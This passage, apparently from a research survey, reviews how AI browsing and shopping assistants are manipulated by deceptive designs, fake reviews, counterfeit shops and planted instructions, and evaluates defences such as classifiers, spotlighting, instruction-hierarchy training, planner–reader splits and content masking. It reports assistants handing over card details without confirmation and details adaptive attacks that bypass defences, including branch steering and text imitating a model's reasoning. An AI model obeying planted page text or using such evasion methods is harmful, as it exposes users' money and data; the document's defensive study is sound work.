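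People failed at almost the same rate in the two experiments, yet assistants did far worse in DECEPTICON. One reason may be that Cuvin and colleagues made their generated designs harder after watching an assistant attempt them. This can't be the whole explanation, because designs from real sites still succeeded in 55.0% to 71.4% of attempts. The instructions also differed. Guo and colleagues wrote precise requests, often naming the exact item, and false signs of popularity almost never worked. Some of DECEPTICON's tasks asked for the "best" product, so claims of popularity or scarcity could affect the choice. There, false signs of popularity succeeded in 60.0% to 94.1% of attempts by assistants, compared with 17.7% of attempts by people. Assistants are probably harder to manipulate when the user names a specific product than when she asks for the best one.

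Both comparisons have limits. Guo and colleagues' participants were young, well educated and frequent online shoppers, so they may have been harder to fool than the average customer. During their tests, OpenAI's assistant often stopped to ask for confirmation. An automatic reply granted permission each time, but a real user might have refused.

Warnings about deceptive designs help somewhat. Ersoy and colleagues tested six assistants, each with up to three models, on mock websites with a single deceptive design, which succeeded 41% of the time. Their most effective prompt gave step-by-step instructions for avoiding that particular design, but reduced susceptibility by only about 32%. In DECEPTICON, using a second model to point out suspicious elements worked better than general warnings. The share of tasks completed rose from 23.4% to 58.3%, though the same assistants completed almost all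 the tasks on honest pages.

### False reasons for ordinary requests

A page can also make a harmful request look like part of the task, as WebTrap does. *When Bots Take the Bait* (Wu, Hong and colleagues, January 2026) tested five open-source assistants, all running on GPT-4o, against this kind of social engineering. The test pages used an ordinary form field or pop-up to request something, such as a bank card number or permission to use the camera, and gave a false reason for the request.

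They combined five kinds of false reason with four harmful outcomes, and varied how well each fitted the user's request and the facts the user had supplied. They repeated this across five settings, such as shopping and job applications, to make 500 tasks. The attack succeeded in 67.5% of tasks on average, and in at least 62.6% for every assistant. When the harmful action contradicted the user's request, the attack succeeded in just over half of tasks. When the action seemed to fit the request but went further than the user intended, the success rate was between 72% and 75%.

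In one experiment, assistants were more likely to comply with a harmful request at the end of a course registration form when the page tied it to the user's task. With no reason given, they complied 55.0% of the time. The rate rose to 78.4% when the page said the step would complete the registration the user wanted, and fell to 48.4% when the page mentioned a different course.

On copies of 26 real websites, the success rate of the deception was 12.4% lower. Much of the drop came from assistants clicking the wrong element or crashing, so this is weak evidence of better judgement. All of these results depend on GPT-4o, an old model, so they are not a reliable estimate of the success rate against a current product.

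### Counterfeit shops

In a fake shop, the attacker controls every part of the page, including the price, the reviews and the payment form. Iqbal describes a 2025 test in which researchers asked Comet to buy an Apple Watch from a fake Walmart shop. In some runs, Comet filled in the user's saved address and card details and completed the purchase within seconds, without asking for confirmation.

The test shows that Comet could miss, or fail to act on, signs that a shop was fake. It does not show how often Comet would have chosen such a shop by itself, because the researchers directed it there. Buying from a fake shop is also worse than buying the wrong earbuds, because the attacker receives the user's card details and may never send anything.

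### Why limiting permissions does not solve this

A least-privilege defence gives the assistant only the access and actions its task requires. If the user wants earbuds, the defence can block password changes. But to choose the best-reviewed pair, the assistant must be able to read reviews and add a product to the basket, and those two permissions are enough for a false rating to mislead it into adding the wrong pair.

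Villa and Tan say that Prismata does not cover fake reviews that change the assistant's choice, a problem they think the model's own reasoning is better suited to handle. The evidence for relying on the model's reasoning is mixed. Newer models resisted the crude claims in Magentic Marketplace, but capable models still fell for many of the designs in DECEPTICON.

Knowing who wrote each part of the page is not enough to protect the assistant from false facts and deceptive design either. The shop calculates the average rating, so the number may appear to be the shop's own statement even though it depends on strangers' reviews. A pre-ticked warranty does come from the shop. Iqbal's defence assumes that the site's owner is honest, so it does not cover counterfeit shops either. Even a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content but cannot act, could pass on a false rating in a well-formed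 answer.

### Checks before buying

An assistant can compare an important claim with sources the seller does not control. If a review says the shop has replaced the £60 earbuds with the £79 pair, the manufacturer's site may show otherwise. The sources have to be independent, because a second shop that imports its reviews from the first adds no new evidence. But in Bansal and colleagues' simulation, raising the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o and by 65.4% with Claude Sonnet 4. Every extra site is also another place where an attacker could plant an instruction. A few targeted checks therefore seem better than a long search.

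Cross-checking is unlikely to expose a false difference of 0.1 stars, because honest ratings vary that much between shops. A better rule would treat such a small difference as a tie, so the assistant would choose the cheaper earbuds. If individual ratings typically vary by about one star, the uncertainty in an average of 70 reviews is roughly 1/√70, or 0.12 stars. A seller could still post more false reviews, but raising the original average from 4.3 to 4.6 would take 45 of them instead of ten.

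Some checks don't require the model to judge whether a claim is true. The harness can enforce a spending limit and compare the final basket with the user's request. The limit alone may not be enough, since adding a £15 warranty to the £60 earbuds brings the total to £75, which is still under her £80 budget. Comparing each item with her request would catch the warranty.

To catch counterfeit shops, the harness can compare the site's exact address with a list of merchants the user already knows. A fake Walmart would fail this check however convincing its pages were. An honest shop the user had never used would also fail, so the harness would need to ask her or refuse to pay. The check does not catch fake reviews at a shop on the list.

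Wu and colleagues tested a broader check called SUPERVISOR. Before the assistant acts, a separate model checks whether the page conflicts with facts supplied with the task and whether the action exceeds what the user authorised. This reduced the attack success rate by an average of 78.1% compared with no defence. Completion of ordinary tasks fell only from 81.7% to 79.0%, and running time rose by 7.7%. These results are good, but many of the test prompts included the fact needed to expose the deception. In one job application, the prompt included the fact that the official process required no sensitive information, which a real user would rarely mention. The researchers also switched off SUPERVISOR's optional link safety checks because they hosted the test pages on their own machines, and they did not test attacks adapted to the defence. A false earbud rating would probably pass, since it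 wouldn't conflict with any known fact and the user had authorised the purchase.

When the evidence is still uncertain, the assistant can report what it found instead of buying. For the earbuds, it could give both prices and ratings, the number of reviews behind each rating, and any disagreement with other sources. This gives the user more information than a yes-or-no question before payment. The assistant should also state the full cost itself, because people in Guo and colleagues' tests missed hidden information more than 80% of the time when they had to find it on the page.

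## Filtering, marking and training against hostile text

Developers can try to stop a model from obeying instructions planted in the pages it reads. They can clean each page first, mark the text that strangers wrote, train the model to rank the user's instructions above the page's, or scan each page with a separate classifier. These methods target planted instructions, so they do little about false facts such as a fake earbud rating.

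### Cleaning the page

Cleaning removes content that the user can't see or the task doesn't need, such as comments in the page's code, text hidden by styling, and advert frames. The harness applies fixed rules, so no model has to judge whether the text is hostile.

How much cleaning helps depends on where attackers put their instructions. Khodayari and colleagues could confirm that under 2% of the instructions they found on the public web were visible to people, so cleaning would probably remove most of that collection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Perplexity and Purdue University combined 32,187 instructions from pages that a deployed browser assistant had read with 6,488 from an earlier collection. Only about 6% were in code comments, attributes, hidden text or hidden form fields, while about three-quarters were in ordinary paragraphs, users' posts and shared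 documents. The 6% is probably too low, because the researchers kept an instruction only if it appeared in every view of the page, including a screenshot, moving it if necessary. Even so, tens of thousands of these instructions were in text that a cleaner would keep.

Cleaning can also remove things the assistant needs. Legitimate sites include hidden text for screen readers, and capable models finished more of Enomoto and colleagues' office tasks when they read the full HTML. Advert frames are safer to drop, but many third parties write directly into the page. If the harness cleans the text but also supplies a screenshot, faint text can still reach the model through the image. None of these methods removes the hostile earbuds review, because it is visible and relevant to the purchase.

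### Marking strangers' text

If a review has to stay, the harness can at least label it. Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, proposed altering untrusted text in a recognisable way and telling the model never to obey text altered like that. They tested three versions:

- Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text.
- Datamarking puts a symbol between all the words, so a review might reach the model as "Great^sound^and^a^comfortable^fit".
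- Encoding converts the text into a code such as base64, which capable models can read directly.

The test used 1,000 documents, each containing an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarized the documents, the attack worked on 50% to 60% of them. Telling the model to ignore such instructions made almost no difference. Delimiters cut the success rate by about half, datamarking cut it to 3.1%, and encoding to zero. Datamarking did not measurably lower scores on four standard language tests. Encoding made GPT-3.5 Turbo perform much worse, but GPT-4 still performed well.

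Hines and colleagues thought the marks helped the model recognise where text came from. Google DeepMind's researchers later concluded, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), that inserting a marker every eight characters into emails works mainly by breaking up the tokens of the attack's key phrases. They expected the method to work poorly in some languages. If they are right, the model hasn't learned to distrust the text, and an attacker could look for wording that survives the markers. Spotlighting also works by changing text, so it can't mark words inside a screenshot.

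### Training the model to rank instructions

Training tries to build the distrust into the model itself. OpenAI's models learn to rank instructions by source: first the system's rules, then the app developer's, then the user's, and last anything a tool returns, which includes web pages. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, write this as a rule. Let B_{i−1} be the set of responses that the higher-ranked sources still allow, and C_i the set that satisfies the next source's instructions. Then

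B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i if the two sets overlap, and B_i = B_{i−1} if they don't.

If the user sets a limit of £80 and a page tells the assistant to buy a £200 pair of earbuds, no response satisfies both, so the model ignores the page. But if a review asks the assistant to post a comment as well as buy the earbuds, one response can satisfy both, because the user never forbade comments. Taken literally, the rule lets the assistant obey the review, a gap that WebTrap also exploits. The model has to infer that the user would not want the comment posted.

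To train the ranking, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues wrote simple tasks with a high-priority instruction, such as keeping a PIN secret, and a blank space for a lower-priority message. A second model filled the space with an attack, tried it on the model in training, and revised it using the result. A short program then checked whether the final response followed the high-priority instruction, and the model in training received a reward if it did. Some tasks contained harmless requests that looked forbidden, so that the model couldn't succeed by refusing everything.

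The training raised GPT-5 Mini's average score on 16 tests from 84.1% to 94.1%, and its score against people who adapted their attacks from 63.8% to 88.2%. The model did equally well on science questions afterwards, but its win rate in chat comparisons with an older model fell from 71% to 66%. Most of the tasks involved short conversations, so these gains may not carry over fully to a long shopping session.

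A model trained on a fixed collection of attacks learns the patterns in that collection and remains vulnerable to others. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, therefore trained an attacking model and several defending models against each other. The attacker could change one search result or a few minor files, and received a reward when its attack succeeded. The defenders received a reward for resisting the attack and finishing the original task, so they could not earn it by refusing to work. OpenAI used this attacker to train GPT-5.6. The attacker succeeded against every earlier GPT-5 model and found more working attacks than human testers did. In one attack, it wrote a search result that imitated the defending model's reasoning, and the defender treated the planted text as its own reasoning. Wallace and colleagues call GPT-5.6 their most robust model so far but say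 that robustness is far from solved.

### How page classifiers work

A separate classifier scans the page for attacks and reports the result to the harness. The harness can then act even if the main model would have followed the attack's instructions.

Zhang, Tenenholtz and colleagues (2025), in *BrowseSafe*, built a benchmark for browser assistants. They made 14,719 pages of realistic HTML, based on content that a working assistant had read, and planted invented attacks in some of them. They also added harmless features that resemble attacks, such as hidden form fields that hold security tokens. Across more than 20 detectors, average accuracy fell from 90.2% on pages without these lookalikes to 81.2% on pages with three.

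The detector is a medium-sized language model that the researchers trained on these pages. It reads the raw page rather than a summary, which an attack could already have distorted. The harness splits a long page into chunks and scans them in parallel while the main model plans its next step. If the detector flags any chunk, the harness replaces the entire page with a notice that leaves out the attack's details. This rule can catch an attack anywhere on the page, but it also makes false alarms more likely on long pages.

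BrowseSafe caught 84.1% of hostile pages. Zhang and colleagues set its threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate, although their published accuracy implies a rate of about 1.7% on the test pages. BrowseSafe took under a second, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds and was too slow to check every page.

BrowseSafe++ kept most of the invented attacks, added about five times as many real ones, and gave every hostile page a clean twin, identical except for the planted instruction. The resulting detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, is much smaller than the first. Its training minimises the ordinary classification error plus a penalty for each pair,

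λ · softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻)),

where f is the detector's score, x⁺ the hostile page, x⁻ its clean twin, and λ the weight of the penalty. Softplus is a smooth function that approaches zero once the hostile page outscores its twin by well over the margin m. Since the twins share their topic and layout, the detector can't reduce the penalty by learning which kinds of page tend to be hostile.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) took a third approach in *WebAgentGuard*. They used GPT-5 to generate websites on 164 topics and planted instructions at random places in them. Their detector reads the user's request, the page's text and a screenshot, and reasons before it answers. It runs in parallel with the assistant and takes about three seconds, while the assistant takes five to eight to choose an action. If the detector flags the page, the harness asks the user whether to continue.

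### What the classifiers catch and miss

The BrowseSafe++ test pages are half hostile and half clean, so the share of hostile pages caught can be calculated from the published accuracy and false-alarm rate. GPT-6 Astra received a written detection policy but no special training. Markdown is a plain-text format that keeps headings and links but drops most of the code.

| View of the page | BrowseSafe-Guard: hostile pages caught | BrowseSafe-Guard: clean pages flagged | GPT-6 Astra: hostile pages caught | GPT-6 Astra: clean pages flagged |
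|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98% | 1.4% | 97% | 14.3% |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.4% | 97% | 15.1% |
| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.8% | 96% | 13.8% |
| Screenshot | 93% | 6.1% | not tested | not tested |

A small trained detector caught about as many attacks as a leading general model, with far fewer false alarms. A detector can also miss an attack in one view of a page that it catches in another. The open-weight model gpt-oss-20b caught 73.7% of hostile pages in its best single view and 87.7% when a flag in any of the three text views counted, though this would also add false alarms.

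These scores probably overstate how well the detectors work. The collection includes only pages that an existing classifier flagged or that matched a list of suspicious patterns, so it leaves out attacks that evaded both. In addition, about 96% of the instructions were blunt commands. In the first BrowseSafe tests, detectors averaged 84.9% accuracy on blunt commands but only 74.6% on attacks written in the style of the surrounding page, which are closer to the restructuring email that worked against ChatGPT.

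Attacks that used languages other than English were the hardest type in those tests, with an average accuracy of 76.0%. BrowseSafe++ does not show whether newer detectors do better, because Chen, Zhang and colleagues recorded languages but did not report detection rates for each one. In about a quarter of their pairs, the instruction and the page had no language in common, usually because the instruction was in English and the page was not. That mismatch might make some attacks easier to spot.

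Detection can also be less accurate on new kinds of attack. Zhang and colleagues retrained BrowseSafe without some kinds of example, then tested it on those. Its F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of flags that are right, fell from 0.905 to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 on attacks in unfamiliar places on the page. It did not fall on unfamiliar websites. Attackers keep changing their methods. The BrowseSafe++ collection had 481 distinct combinations of attack type, placement and goal at the end of 2025 and 614 by September 2026.

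WebAgentGuard shows the same gap between familiar and unfamiliar attacks. On pages like those it was trained on, the larger version caught 98.4% of attacks with no false alarms. Against deceptive pop-ups on popular websites, it caught 90.2%, and the published figures imply that it flagged about 8% of clean pages. In some errors, it identified the planted instruction but failed to account for it later in its reasoning and classified the page as safe.

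A model that can recognise an attack may still go along with it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues had 15 models classify pages and, separately, carry out tasks on them. In 74% of the cases where a model at least partly followed a planted instruction, the same model had flagged that page as an attack when asked to classify it. This is a strong argument for running a separate scan and sending its result to the harness.

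### When almost every alarm is false

Hostile pages are much rarer on the web than in test collections, where they are as common as clean ones. Suppose 1 page in 10,000 is hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. Those detection rates are realistic for a good detector. At a stricter setting, BrowseSafe-Guard catches about 97% of hostile HTML pages and flags 0.8% of clean ones.

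Out of a million pages, 100 are hostile, and the detector flags 95 of them. It also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean pages. The share of flagged pages that are hostile is therefore

95 / (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%.

Catching every hostile page would raise the share of correct flags only to 1.0%, while cutting false alarms to 1 in 10,000 clean pages would raise it to 49%. Khodayari and colleagues found about 1 hostile page in 124,000 in Common Crawl. At that rate, and with the original false-alarm rate, fewer than one flag in a thousand would be correct, although an assistant that reads forums and email probably encounters attacks more often.

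The data collected for BrowseSafe++ gives a rough idea of how often a production classifier's flags are right. The researchers started with about 1.15 million pages. The classifier had flagged about 603,000 of them, and pattern matching had found the rest. After the researchers removed duplicates, three AI models judged that only 58,036 of the remaining pages, or 5.3%, contained a real attack. Even if the classifier had flagged all of these, only about one in ten of its flags would have been right.

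False alarms also add up over a task. If the assistant reads 20 pages to compare earbuds, and each clean page has an independent 1% chance of being flagged, about 18% of such tasks will include at least one false alarm. At the 7.4% rate for Markdown, the figure is 79%.

Nearly all flagged pages will be harmless, so if the harness blocks them, the user may never see the best offer. In one BrowseSafe++ experiment, blocking reduced completion of ordinary tasks from 97.9% to 91.2%. Asking the user about every flag is hardly better, because she would see about 105 false warnings for each real one and would probably stop reading them.

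Restricting actions makes a false alarm less disruptive. The assistant can read a flagged review page and compare prices, but it needs approval before it pays, posts or sends data to another site. Most flagged pages never lead to such an action, so the user rarely notices. Anthropic does something similar in Claude's browser extension, where a flag changes how the model behaves. Zhang and colleagues suggest sending borderline pages to a slower, more capable model and tightening later checks on the assistant's actions when a page looks doubtful, though they had not measured the benefit. They also point out that a system that handles flags efficiently could accept false-alarm rates of 5% or 10% and catch more attacks.

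The detector in the example still misses 5 of the 100 hostile pages. A harness that relaxed its rules whenever a page passed the scan would relax them for those five pages too. It therefore makes sense to tighten the limits on what the assistant may do when a page is flagged, but not to loosen them just because a page passed.

### Attackers who adapt

The 5% figure also depends on attackers not responding to the detector. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by a team that included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against attackers who do respond. Most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but the team bypassed all 12, most with success rates above 90%. Some of the 12 protect against users who try to misuse a model. The rest deal with planted instructions and include all the methods above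 except cleaning.

The earlier tests had mostly reused fixed lists of attacks that worked on older models. Nasr and colleagues instead tested each defence with a program that proposed attacks, scored the results and used the most promising attempts to write the next ones. They also ran a competition in which more than 500 people attacked the defences by hand.

On AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks in which an AI agent uses services such as email and banking, fixed attacks succeeded against spotlighting in as few as 1% of cases, while the adaptive search succeeded in more than 95%. Against Meta SecAlign, a model trained to resist planted instructions, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with the adaptive search. Three of the four classifiers tested let through more than 90% of the adaptive attacks, and the fourth let through 71%. Many of the successful attacks looked like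 routine procedure and contained nothing obviously harmful, so a classifier strict enough to stop them would also have flagged a lot of legitimate text.

This test did not cover every version of these methods. Nasr and colleagues describe using delimiters for spotlighting, the form that Hines and colleagues had advised against. Their search also had access to the classifiers' confidence scores, which a real attacker might not see. They blame the trained models' failure on training against fixed sets of attacks, and note that in image recognition only training against freshly optimised attacks produced real robustness. IH-Challenge and GPT-Red both train in roughly that way, so the result for Meta SecAlign doesn't show that they would fail as badly.

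### What the layers cost an attacker

Supporters of these methods reply that a defense can be worth having even if an expert can get past it. Nasr and colleagues partly agree, calling classifiers limited but useful because they are easy to add and stop unsophisticated attacks. Most of the hostile instructions that researchers have found on live websites are unsophisticated.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured how much a classifier slows an attacker who adapts. They gave an automated attacker up to 64 attempts at each of 1,024 tasks against an assistant running on Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, with and without the BrowseSafe-Guard classifier. The attack success rate is the share of tasks in which at least one attempt worked.

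| | Without the classifier | With the classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Original attack, one attempt | 4.0% | 1.4% |
| Up to 8 attempts | 78.9% | 60.4% |
| Up to 64 attempts | 93.6% | 84.2% |
| Up to 64 attempts, attacks that had to change something, such as a file or message | 82.1% | 66.7% |
| Average attempts used | 9.7 | 17.0 |

The classifier stopped about two-thirds of the original attacks that would have worked, but it less than doubled the effort needed to produce an adapted attack that worked. Seven more attempts are very little work for an attacker with an automated tool. He can practise in private, on a copy of the shop's page with his own account, and post only the finished review.

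The choice of model made a larger difference. Without a classifier, the adaptive attacker succeeded in 93.6% of tasks against Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and 30.7% against Claude Sonnet 5. When the attack had to change something rather than just alter the answer, its success rate against Sonnet 5 fell to 7.9%.

Newer models are harder still to attack, as Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, found at Google DeepMind in November 2026. They set 16 cooperating AI agents to attack models in 100 simulated tasks. The agents shared notes and could query the target up to 320 times per task. Their aim was to trigger one irrelevant action, such as recording someone's blood pressure while the model was booking a tutor. With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, the targets resisted in these shares of tasks:

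| Target model | First 150 queries | All 320 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted every attack of up to 150 queries when the attacker was one of the three older Gemini models. Training has therefore made attacks much harder, at least against the best models. But this protection weakens as attackers get better models, and assistants built on cheap open-weight models have hardly any.

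These figures may overstate the danger to a shopper. The irrelevant actions were harmless, so the models had less reason to refuse them than to refuse a request for the user's card number. The attackers could also tune each attack to one known task, whereas someone who posts a review has to guess what the user asked for. Kurakin and colleagues had also switched off Google's protections outside the model. In a smaller comparison on 80 AgentDojo tasks, they left those protections on for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the weakest of the Gemini models, and used a less capable attacker limited to 25 queries. The attacker still succeeded in six tasks. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should combine training with other layers of defence.

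## Keeping untrusted text away from the model that decides

Filters and training still leave the model that acts exposed to hostile text, so an attacker can keep trying new wording. Developers can instead have one model choose the actions without reading untrusted text, and a second model read that text without being able to act. This is difficult on the web because the model that chooses the actions has to see a page to know what a click on it will do.

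### A planner and a reader

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed dividing the work of an email assistant between two models. A privileged model takes the user's request and can use tools, such as one that sends messages. A quarantined model reads untrusted content and has no tools. Ordinary software, which Willison calls the controller, passes material between them.

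Suppose the user asks for a summary of her latest email. The privileged model tells the controller to fetch it. The controller stores the text under a name such as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only the name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1, and the controller sends the text to the quarantined model and stores the result as $VAR2. The privileged model then tells the controller to display $VAR2. If the email contains an order to delete all her messages, the quarantined model may try to obey, but it has no tool for deleting anything.

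Willison allowed one exception, for a quarantined model that only has to sort text into fixed categories. The controller can check that the model's answer is one of those categories and pass it on. He later described a similar idea from a 2025 paper by Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, in which a separate model reads each file and answers only whether the file is one of this month's invoices.

Willison himself called the two-model design "pretty bad". It is complicated to build, and one mistake that passes a stranger's text to the privileged model undoes the protection. An attacker could also use the summary shown to the user to try to trick her into copying her private data to another site.

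In 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind pointed out another weakness in the design. Suppose the user asks the assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in some meeting notes. The privileged model correctly plans to find the notes, extract the address, and send the document. But the quarantined model does the extraction, and hostile text in the notes can make it return the attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the original plan and sends the document to the attacker.

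The researchers' own system, CaMeL, addresses this. Willison explains in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that the privileged model writes its whole plan as a short program before the notes are read. A special interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from, so it can apply rules to an address taken from an untrusted source.

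CaMeL therefore deals with two separate problems. Control-flow integrity means that strangers' text cannot change which actions the assistant may take, in what order or under what conditions. Data-flow security means that strangers' text cannot corrupt the values those actions use, such as Bob's address. Most designs for browser assistants offer only control-flow integrity, so a false review cannot change the plan to buy earbuds but can still determine which pair the assistant puts in the basket.

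### Planning without seeing the page

CaMeL works with tools that always do the same thing, such as a function that sends email. A click, however, might buy the earbuds or open an advert. A planner without access to the shop's page can't locate the basket button, or check whether a cookie notice covers it or whether the user must choose a colour first.

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, tried to write plans that cover all these possibilities. In their single-shot planning, the privileged model writes one program with a branch for each situation it can foresee. When the program runs, a quarantined model describes the screen, and another model call checks a prediction about it, such as whether a cookie notice is visible. The yes-or-no result selects one of the prewritten branches. If that branch contains a click, the quarantined model supplies the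 coordinates.

These plans are long. On AgentDojo's simulated email and banking tasks, CaMeL's plans averaged 52 lines of code and about four branches. On OSWorld, a set of tasks in Chrome and desktop applications, the new plans averaged 213 lines and 40 branches, and each run left about half of the plan unused.

Foerster and colleagues say that their system retains up to 57% of the performance of leading models. That figure comes from 109 tasks, apparently those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With the defence, the assistant solved 57% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28% on the first attempt. A user who is buying something can't let the assistant try five times and keep the best result. The comparison is somewhat harsh, since an undefended assistant would also fail some of these tasks on a second try, but single-shot planning clearly made the assistant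 much less capable.

An attacker can also exploit the plan's branches. In an attack that Foerster and colleagues call branch steering, an advert imitates a cookie notice. The plan includes a step to dismiss cookie notices, so the quarantined model supplies the advert's position and the assistant clicks through to the attacker's site. The planner never reads the advert, and every action is in its plan. Checking the click against the DOM stopped the attack for simple adverts but not for more elaborate ones. Asking a second model to check the screenshot didn't reliably stop it either.

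*Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (2026) makes the same point about clicks chosen in advance, and proposes replacing them with functions written for each website. The Baya system, described in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, works this way. Before the assistant visits the shop, a model writes a program using a catalogue of the shop's functions, such as searching for products or adding one to the basket. The model tests the program on invented data before a separate process runs it on the live site. If the program fails, the model can revise it up to three times, but it sees only technical error messages and no text from the site.

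Baya completed 77.8% of 581 tasks on working copies of a shop, its administration pages, a forum and GitLab. An ordinary assistant with the same catalogue completed 66.7%, and one that used only the browser completed 55.1%. On WASP, a collection of attacks planted in GitLab and the forum, no attack succeeded against Baya, while 16.2% and 25.5% succeeded against the two ordinary assistants. Baya was slower, averaging 327 seconds per task compared with 87 and 60 for the other two.

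Planning without seeing the site's content therefore doesn't have to make an assistant less capable, if someone has already described the site in detail. Baya's developers did this by hand. The forum's programming interface covered only a third of its tasks, so they wrote browser scripts for the rest. The shop's documentation listed size and colour as optional, although orders for some products fail without them. When a user finds cheap earbuds at a shop she has never used, her assistant will have no such description of the site.

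Some tasks can't be planned in advance. If the user tells the assistant to find an email from her boss and follow its instructions, the actions depend on the email. An earlier analysis of the standard tests from which Baya's were drawn found no such tasks, but 19% of the tests did need a model to interpret text along the way. Buying the best-reviewed earbuds requires this kind of interpretation, and Baya's guarantee doesn't cover reviews that mislead the assistant about which pair to buy.

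### Masking what strangers wrote

Nikolić and colleagues let the assistant see the page but hide the untrusted parts. On the earbuds page, Untrusted Content Masking replaces each review and advert with a labelled placeholder before the harness takes a screenshot. The assistant still sees the shop's layout, the price and the "add to basket" button, and it can choose each action after looking at the current page.

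When the assistant needs information from a review, it sends the quarantined model three things: the placeholder's identifier, a question, and the type of answer it will accept. The permitted types are yes or no, a whole number, a decimal number, a date, and a choice from a list. For example, the question might be how many stars the reviewer gave, with the answer restricted to a whole number from one to five. The quarantined model reads that one review and answers, and the harness forwards the answer only if it fits the type. The harness discards the quarantined model's reasoning because it could repeat the attacker's words.

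A hostile review can change a 2 to a 5, but a number can't contain an instruction to post the user's address. To make it harder to pass sentences through in pieces, the assistant must specify a range when it asks for a number, may offer at most ten choices, and may ask about each element at most five times per task.

Nikolić and colleagues tested the design on ten websites they built, including a bank, a shop, an email service and a job board. Each site had ten tasks, half of which required information from untrusted content. Three models completed about as many tasks with masking as without it. The typical cost per task rose to between 1.05 and 1.84 times the original, depending on the model and the kind of task. About 15% of tasks became cheaper, probably because the assistant had less clutter to read.

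Typed answers weren't always enough on GitLab, where the assistant could not complete four of 41 kinds of task because they required free text, such as a contributor's name or the contents of a file. Nikolić and colleagues added a fallback in which the quarantined model may return text if the user reads and approves it, and the assistant then did as well as it had without masking. A shopper who asks what reviewers complain about would need the same fallback, and her protection would depend on how carefully she reads the text before approving it.

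The security test used strengthened versions of the WASP attacks on GitLab, because the originals no longer worked on recent models. The user's task was changed so that the assistant had to read the hostile text, the titles were disguised, and another model revised attacks that failed. The strengthened attacks succeeded 17% of the time against an undefended assistant running on Claude Sonnet 4, 8% of the time when a prompt warned it about attacks, and never with masking.

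This result alone is fairly weak evidence, because there were only 12 attacker goals and most attacks failed even without a defence. The design itself is stronger evidence, since a sentence can't pass through an answer that has to be a number. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* also found no successful attacks against masking in a separate test on GitLab. There the masked assistant completed 75.3% of tasks, 17.6 percentage points fewer than Baya, and took an average of 469 seconds.

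Nikolić and colleagues also considered an attacker who could make the quarantined model give any answer of the right type. On GitLab, such an attacker could mostly just make tasks fail, but in two cases the assistant acted on the wrong item. In one, the assistant was looking for a particular project among masked names, so it asked about each name in turn and accepted the first "yes", which was for the attacker's project. A shopping assistant looking for a particular model of earbuds among sellers' listings could make the same mistake. Asking about every listing before choosing would help, because two positive answers would suggest that something was wrong.

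The quarantined model reads each review in a separate call, which limits the damage any one review can do. If a review contains an instruction to describe every rival product as bad, the instruction affects only the answer about that review. But ten fake five-star reviews would still produce ten answers of 5.

### Disabling what the task does not need

Prismata, the defence by Villa, Ozdarendeli, Tan and Popa, lets the acting model read some text written by strangers. If the user asks for the best-reviewed earbuds, the assistant reads the reviews in full, and Prismata then limits which controls it can use.

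A policy model first reads only the user's request and decides which authors' content the task needs. For a request about earbuds, it would keep the reviews and remove the adverts. The model sees nothing from the page, so a hostile review can't influence it.

Prismata then examines each button, link and form field. In the DOM, every element sits inside a chain of containers that leads up to the root of the page. For the account settings link, a model receives only the user's request, the link's text and that chain. The hostile review is elsewhere in the tree, so it can't mislead the model into treating a password change as part of buying earbuds. The model marks the settings link as outside the task.

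A further check works down the chain one level at a time to find out who wrote each part. When it reaches a container with a name or heading such as "Customer reviews", it labels everything inside as users' content without reading further. This content becomes read-only, so the assistant can read a review but can't press the reply button beneath it.

The two checks each set a limit on what the assistant may do with an element e, and the harness applies the stricter one:

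permission(e) = min(permission from the task check, permission from the authorship check).

The harness removes or disables elements in the assistant's view and rejects any action on a control that the labels don't permit. Ordinary code enforces these restrictions, so the assistant can't override them with an argument.

An attacker could still mislead both checks if their text is in the chain above the control they want and nothing before it shows that a stranger wrote it. Villa and colleagues searched for such places among 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 saved pages. Only 1,086 pieces had a control inside them, and 94 of those, about 0.1% of the total, lacked an earlier warning sign. Of the 94, 79 were ordinary links and 15 were riskier controls such as buttons and form fields.

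These counts suggest the problem is rare on existing pages, though Villa and colleagues used language models to label the pages. The counts don't measure how likely an attack is to succeed, because an attacker can search for the exceptions. A labelling model can also make mistakes even without hostile text.

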